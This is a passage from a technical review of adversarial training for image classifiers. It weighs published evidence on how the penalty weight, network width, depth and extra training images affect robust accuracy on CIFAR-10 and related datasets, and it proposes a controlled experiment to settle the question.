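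An experiment by Gowal and colleagues suggests the same thing. They made standard adversarial training harsher by enlarging the training attack from 8/255 to 9.6/255, which raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 by 1.01 points without extra photographs and by 0.36 points with them. But the heavier penalty must have done more than reduce overfitting, because Wu and colleagues' schedule already avoided most overfitting and the best λ still rose with width.

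### The TRADES sweep of October 2026

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ExGrad*, trained a WRN-28-4 on CIFAR-10 without extra images, using TRADES weights of 3, 6 and 9. The results are averages over three runs:

| TRADES weight | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84.94% | 50.23% | 47.51% |
| 6 | 84.21% | 52.33% | 49.53% |
| 9 | 82.40% | 53.12% | 49.88% |

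The best weight was the highest Ye and colleagues tried, even on this fairly small network. Raising it from 6 to 9 added 0.35 points under AutoAttack and lowered natural accuracy by 1.81 points. This roughly agrees with Wu and colleagues, who found a best λ of 12 under PGD for a widen factor of 5. But we can't tell from this result whether the best weight depends on width, because Ye and colleagues trained WRN-34-10 only with methods other than TRADES. They also chose the saved copy of each network by its PGD accuracy on the test images, which slightly inflates all the scores.

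Their own method, ExGrad, computes three gradients of the loss with respect to the weights for each batch: one on clean images, one on attacked images, and one on attacked images with perturbed weights. It then combines them with coefficients that add up to 1 and may be negative. On WRN-28-4, the coefficient of the clean gradient was usually negative, averaging −0.326 at the best checkpoints for one setting. The general loss also gives the natural loss a negative coefficient, 1 − λ, when λ is above 1. A coefficient of −0.326 would correspond to λ of about 1.33.

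ExGrad's radius R limits how far its coefficients can move from equal shares, and a larger radius made the clean coefficient more negative on WRN-28-4. Under AutoAttack, WRN-28-4 and WRN-34-10 both did best at 0.8, the smallest of three radii, though one might expect WRN-34-10 to do better with a larger radius if wider networks needed a heavier penalty. Raising the radius to 1.2 lowered accuracy from 51.25% to 49.96% on WRN-28-4 and from 53.98% to 51.00% on WRN-34-10, so the larger network lost more than twice as much.

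This is indirect evidence against Wu and colleagues' rule, because the radius limits the coefficients and is not a penalty weight, weight perturbation already provides some stability, and WRN-34-10 differs from WRN-28-4 in depth as well as width. Evaluating with 20-step PGD would also have led to the opposite conclusion about the radius, since raising it from 0.8 to 1.2 improved both networks by more than two points under that attack.

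### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive test would vary width and λ together, with and without generated images, and keep everything else the same. For example, it could train WRN-34-5, WRN-34-10 and WRN-34-20 with TRADES at weights of 4, 6, 9, 14 and 21, each about 1.5 times the last, using three runs for each combination. If 21 worked best for the widest network, the researchers would need to test larger weights, because the true best might be higher.

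Each run would need a separate set of validation images for choosing the checkpoint and the penalty weight, and AutoAttack on the test images for the final score. A stronger attack than 20-step PGD should also guide these choices, since PGD can make the wrong setting look best.

The runs with generated images should all use the same large set, so that differences in image quality can't affect the result. If the run-to-run spread is 0.12 points, as Wang and colleagues measured, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of about 0.1 points, which is small enough to detect a gain of 0.3. Results without extra images vary more. Gowal and colleagues measured a spread of 0.23 points for WRN-28-10, so that half of the experiment may need more runs.

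The experiment would take a lot of compute, but not a prohibitive amount. Wu and colleagues needed 20 GPU hours to train WRN-34-5 for 100 epochs and 32 for WRN-34-10. By the square rule, WRN-34-20 would take at most about 128. Fifteen runs at each width would then take about 2,700 GPU hours without generated images. The same runs with generated images would train for 400 epochs and take about 10,800. The total would be about 13,500 GPU hours, similar to the more than ten thousand that Debenedetti and colleagues used for their 320 networks.

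If the best weight rose with width both with and without generated images, Wu and colleagues would be right, and a fixed weight of 5 would hold back the largest networks. If it rose only without generated images, the heavier penalty would mainly make up for scarce data, and current practice would be sound for networks trained on millions of images. The researchers should also record the natural loss and the penalty at the end of each training run. WAR predicts that their ratio will be about the same at the best weight for every width, but no one has tested this alongside a manual search on a network wider than WRN-34-10.

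## How much robust accuracy does width alone buy?

The experiment on λ has not been done, but several published experiments hold depth fixed and change only the widen factor. Their results agree fairly well. On CIFAR-10, widening a very thin network adds at least 7 points of robust accuracy. Increasing the widen factor of an already wide network from 10 to 20 adds 1 to 2.5 points and more than triples the training time.

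### Pairs that differ only in width

The two networks in each row below have the same depth, training images and loss. "Best λ" means each width uses the penalty weight that gave it the highest score. The larger parameter counts follow from the square rule.

| Source | Networks | Parameters (millions) | Training images | Loss | Attack | Robust accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
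| Wu and colleagues | WRN-34-1 to 34-5 | 0.5 to 12 | CIFAR-10 | TRADES, best λ | PGD, 20 steps | 48.01% to 55.61% | +7.60 |
| Wu and colleagues | WRN-34-5 to 34-10 | 12 to 46 | CIFAR-10 | TRADES, λ = 6 | PGD, 20 steps | 54.45% to 54.18% | −0.27 |
| Wu and colleagues | WRN-34-5 to 34-10 | 12 to 46 | CIFAR-10 | TRADES, best λ | PGD, 20 steps | 55.61% to 56.43% | +0.82 |
| Wu and colleagues | WRN-34-1 to 34-5 | 0.5 to 12 | CIFAR-100 | TRADES, best λ | PGD, 20 steps | 24.28% to 31.57% | +7.29 |
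| Wu and colleagues | WRN-34-5 to 34-10 | 12 to 46 | CIFAR-100 | TRADES, best λ | PGD, 20 steps | 31.57% to 32.98% | +1.41 |
| Rice and colleagues | WRN-28-10 to 28-20 | 36 to 145 | CIFAR-10 | Standard | PGD, 10 steps | 56.8% to 58.2% | +1.4 |
| Gowal and colleagues | WRN-28-10 to 28-20 | 36 to 145 | CIFAR-10 | Standard | Strong mixture | 50.80% to 51.78% | +0.98 |
| Gowal and colleagues | WRN-28-10 to 28-20 | 36 to 145 | CIFAR-10 and 500,000 photographs | Standard | Strong mixture | 58.41% to 59.90% | +1.49 |
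| Wu and colleagues | WRN-28-10 to 28-20 | 36 to 145 | CIFAR-10 and 500,000 photographs | TRADES, λ set by WAR | AutoAttack | 60.02% to 61.84% | +1.82 |

The attacks differ between rows, so only the changes in robust accuracy are comparable, and only roughly. Still, three groups trained both WRN-28-10 and WRN-28-20, and each found that the wider network gained one to two points.

### The first widening is worth the most

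In Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with the best λ, increasing the widen factor from 1 to 5 (about 2.3 doublings) raised robust accuracy by an average of about 3.3 points per doubling. The next doubling, from 5 to 10, added 0.82 points. The contrast is sharper at λ = 6, where robust accuracy rose 6.64 points from 1 to 5 and fell 0.27 points from 5 to 10.

The 0.82 is probably too low, because 20-step PGD flatters the narrower network. Among λ = 6, 12 and 18, the best setting for each width gives these gains from widen factor 5 to 10 under the other attacks:

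| Attack | Gain at λ = 6 | Gain at the best λ for each width |
|---|---|---|
| C&W | +0.88 | +1.29 |
| FAB | +0.55 | +1.51 |
| Square | +0.85 | +1.16 |

FAB lowers both networks' accuracy more than the other attacks Wu and colleagues ran, so its figure of 1.51 points deserves the most weight. Choosing λ by its score on the test images inflates all of these results a little, perhaps more for WRN-34-10, whose scores varied more from run to run.

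PGD also understates the benefit of size in the October 2026 experiments of Ye and colleagues, who trained WRN-28-4 and WRN-34-10 three times each with the same recipe. With standard adversarial training, the larger network led by 1.80 points under 20-step PGD and by 2.72 under AutoAttack (51.84% against 49.12%). With weight perturbation added, the leads were 2.04 and 2.44 points. The table omits these networks because they differ by six layers as well as in width, but the extra layers can't account for much of the lead, since going from 28 to 34 layers added 0.28 points on average in the experiments of Gowal and colleagues described below.

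Most researchers, however, already start at a widen factor of 10, which is past the steep part of the curve. In practice, they need to know how widening beyond 10 affects robust accuracy.

### Twelve sizes, with and without extra photographs

The best evidence comes from Gowal and colleagues, who trained networks with every combination of four depths and three widths on CIFAR-10, using standard adversarial training with ten PGD steps. They trained one set of networks on only the original images, and another on those images plus 500,000 photographs from a large web collection, labelled by an ordinary classifier.

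The test attack ran Auto-PGD with two losses and then MultiTargeted, a margin-loss attack, with ten random restarts of 200 steps. On two published networks, this combination came within 0.06 points of AutoAttack, so its scores are close to leaderboard scores.

| Depth | k = 10 | k = 15 | k = 20 | k = 10, extra photographs | k = 15, extra photographs | k = 20, extra photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
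| 28 | 50.80% | 51.79% | 51.78% | 58.41% | 59.81% | 59.90% |
| 34 | 51.18% | 51.12% | 52.91% | 58.52% | 59.61% | 60.90% |
| 40 | 51.89% | 52.18% | 53.19% | 59.47% | 60.44% | 60.97% |
| 46 | 52.02% | 52.74% | 53.24% | 59.40% | 60.56% | 61.14% |

Doubling the widen factor from 10 to 20 raised robust accuracy at all four depths. Without extra photographs, the gains were 0.98, 1.73, 1.30 and 1.22 points, or 1.31 on average. With extra photographs, they were 1.49, 2.38, 1.50 and 1.74 points, or 1.78 on average.

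Individual cells are much less reliable than these averages. Ten runs of WRN-28-10 had a standard deviation of 0.23 points, so the difference between two individual networks has a standard error of about a third of a point. That could explain results such as WRN-34-15 scoring slightly below WRN-34-10. Averaging over four depths reduces the standard error to about 0.16 points, if the larger networks vary as much as WRN-28-10.

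The WRN-28-10 score is also the average of those ten runs, whereas every other score comes from the better of two runs. Picking the better of two adds at most about 0.13 points, so this difference slightly inflates the gains at depth 28 and doesn't affect the gains at the other three depths.

These networks also provide evidence on whether widening makes correct predictions easier to overturn. With standard adversarial training, Wu and colleagues found that conditional stability under 20-step PGD fell between widen factors 5 and 10. Dividing robust by natural accuracy for the networks of Gowal and colleagues shows no similar fall between 10 and 20, under much stronger attacks. With extra photographs, conditional stability rose at all four depths, by 1.1 to 2.1 points. Without them, it rose at three depths and fell by 0.3 points at depth 28. The fall between 5 and 10 could still be real, since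 the two studies cover different widths, but it doesn't continue from 10 to 20.

### Depth for the same parameters

Widening a network adds capacity but takes much more compute. On Gowal and colleagues' hardware, WRN-28-10 trained in an hour and a half, while WRN-28-20 and WRN-46-15, which both have about 145 million parameters, took about five hours. The deeper, narrower WRN-46-15 was more robust than WRN-28-20, by 0.96 points without extra training photographs and 0.66 points with them.

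The result is less clear for two smaller networks, WRN-46-10 with about 64 million parameters and WRN-28-15 with about 82 million. The deeper WRN-46-10 was 0.23 points ahead without extra photographs and 0.41 points behind with them, but both differences are within the noise.

The whole grid allows a fairer comparison. Going from 28 to 46 layers multiplies the parameters by 1.75 and added 1.21 points on average without extra photographs and 0.99 with them. Doubling the width multiplies the parameters by four. Converted to the gain from each doubling of the parameter count, the averages are:

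| How the network grows | No extra photographs | Extra photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Wider (k = 10 to 20) | +0.65 | +0.89 |
| Deeper (28 to 46 layers) | +1.50 | +1.23 |

For the same number of parameters, adding depth improved robust accuracy more than adding width in both settings, though the gap was much smaller with extra photographs. Searches over network shape also found that the usual robust networks are too wide for their depth. The grid stops at 46 layers, so it doesn't show whether depth can keep replacing width beyond that.

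Other changes to training raised robust accuracy by similar amounts with much less computation. On a WRN-28-10 trained without extra images, switching from standard adversarial training to TRADES added 1.11 points, and averaging the weights during training added between 1.3 and 1.5 at the three slowest averaging rates. Weight averaging adds almost no computation, while doubling the width more than triples the training time for about the same improvement. With limited compute, it therefore makes sense to make these changes before widening the network.

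### Robust overfitting at every width

Rice and colleagues trained 28-layer networks of many widths, up to WRN-28-20, the widest their hardware could hold. They used standard adversarial training for 200 epochs. For each network, they recorded the best robust accuracy at any point in training and the average over the last five epochs.

| Network | Best during training | End of training | Lost to robust overfitting |
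|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 points |
| WRN-28-20 | 58.2% | 51.2% | 7.0 points |

The wider network lost almost as much robust accuracy as the narrower one, so width doesn't eliminate robust overfitting, though it doesn't worsen it either, at least in this range. Rice and colleagues found a large gap between the best and final scores at every width, but the best score kept improving as the networks got wider.

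The final scores followed a different curve. As networks grow, their test error often falls, rises, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The usual explanation is that a network just large enough to fit its training images, including any misleading ones, fits them in a contorted way, while a much larger network can fit them more smoothly. Rice and colleagues saw the same pattern in networks trained to the end. Error began its second fall at a widen factor of about 5, well before the networks were large enough to fit every attacked training image.

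Rice and colleagues concluded that longer training and larger networks have separate effects, although both are often treated as ways of making a model more complex. Longer training lowered robust accuracy at every network size, while larger networks raised it despite overfitting.

The measured gain from width depends on when training stops. From widen factor 10 to 20, the gain is 1.4 points with early stopping and 2.6 without it, so comparing final networks makes the gain look nearly twice as large. When the narrower network is much narrower, the same comparison can instead understate the gain, because very narrow networks lose little robust accuracy from long training. That may be why Mądry and colleagues measured a gain of 2.1 points from a tenfold widening, compared with 6.4 in Wu and colleagues' TRADES runs at λ = 6, which used a schedule designed to avoid overfitting.

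To measure how much choosing the stopping point on the test images inflated their results, Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 training images for a smaller network, a ResNet-18, and used those instead. Robust accuracy was 53.1%, compared with 53.3% when they used the test images. If this 0.2-point bias is similar at both widths, it would largely cancel out when comparing them.

### What extra images change

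In the experiments of Gowal and colleagues, doubling the width raised robust accuracy more when training included extra photographs, at each of the four depths. The average difference is 0.47 points, about twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive. One would expect such a difference from the capacity argument, since a network that has already fitted 50,000 images gains little from more parameters until it has more images to fit. Debenedetti and colleagues likewise found that network size mattered more when training included generated images.

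A comparison by Rice and colleagues suggests the opposite. Without extra images, a wide residual network had about 3.5 points more robust accuracy than a ResNet-18. With 500,000 extra photographs, their ResNet-18 reached 59.8%, only 1.7 points below the 61.5% that Carmon and colleagues had reported for a wide residual network. But those last two networks came from different groups that used different recipes, whereas Gowal and colleagues changed only the size and the data.

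Extra images also make individual results harder to trust. Rice and colleagues found that their ResNet-18 no longer overfitted severely with the extra images, but its robust test accuracy still varied over a range of almost ten points between epochs, long after its training error had levelled off. Choosing a checkpoint carelessly could hide the one or two points that width contributes.

More photographs don't always help a network of fixed size. When Gowal and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 with a million extra photographs instead of 500,000 from the same source, robust accuracy fell from 59.12% to 58.89%. They attribute the drop to lower quality, because the additional images were less likely to show one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A wider network might still have benefited from the larger set, but they made this comparison at only one size.

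### Splitting the gain of WRN-70-16

Gowal and colleagues combined their best choices, which were TRADES, weight averaging, the smooth activation function SiLU, and batches in which 70% of the images were extra photographs. With these, WRN-28-10 reached 62.80% under AutoAttack and WRN-70-16 reached 65.88%. The larger network scored 3.08 points higher, but it has more than seven times as many parameters and is 2.5 times as deep as well as 1.6 times as wide.

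The averages from the grid can be used to split the gain roughly between width and depth. Each doubling of width added 1.78 points with extra photographs, and going from 10 to 16 is 0.68 of a doubling, which gives 1.2 points. The number of blocks per group rises from 4 to 11, or 1.46 doublings, at 1.23 points each, which gives 1.8. The predicted total of 3.0 points is very close to the actual gain, and about 40% of it comes from width.

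The close match may be partly luck, because the same method fails for networks trained without extra photographs. There it predicts that WRN-70-16 will beat WRN-34-20 by about 1.3 points, with its extra depth outweighing its smaller width. WRN-70-16 actually led by 0.34 points (57.20% against 56.86%), and its natural accuracy was slightly lower. With only the original 50,000 training images, extra depth seems to have stopped helping somewhere between 46 and 70 layers.

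The recipe mattered more than size. Under the strong mixture of attacks, WRN-28-10 scored 58.41% with standard adversarial training and the older set of photographs, and 62.76% with the final recipe, a gain of 4.35 points with no additional parameters.

### Beyond CIFAR-10

The best controlled evidence from another dataset is Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, where the gains shrank with width as they did on CIFAR-10. The first widening raised robust accuracy by 7.29 points under PGD and the next doubling by 1.41. Under FAB, the gains were 7.11 and 1.70 points. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, Gowal and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 56.83% for WRN-28-10 and 58.02% for WRN-34-20, a gain of 1.19 points with five times the parameters. Those two networks also differ in depth, and both datasets use 32-by-32 images, as CIFAR-10 does.

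There is little evidence on ImageNet. Wu and colleagues tested one pair of 50-layer networks, and doubling the width raised robust accuracy by 13.3 points. That is far more than any doubling gained on CIFAR, but the figures are hard to compare because Wu and colleagues don't state which attack they used. ImageNet has a thousand classes and over a million training images, so a 50-layer network may lack capacity there about as much as a very thin network does on CIFAR-10.

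Stopping time could distort an ImageNet comparison much more than a CIFAR one. When Rice and colleagues continued training a public ImageNet network with a perturbation bound of 4/255, its robust accuracy fell from a best of 37.3% to 14.5%. If two networks of different widths were stopped at unequally good points in training, their robust accuracy could differ by more than any plausible effect of width.

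Newer work still does not show how much widening helps an adversarially trained ImageNet network. Ye and colleagues included ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset, but trained only WRN-28-4 on it. Zimmerli and colleagues covered many sizes, but mostly without adversarial training, and some of their models trained on carefully selected images beat others trained on much larger, less selective collections.

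For language models, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* gives an exponent of 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78, for how the compute needed to defend Pythia spam classifiers grows with model size. A model ten times larger would therefore need between 2.6 and 6 times as much compute to defend. The models differ in total size, not in width alone, and the training recipe also changed with size, so the exponent can't be converted into points of robust accuracy per doubling of width.
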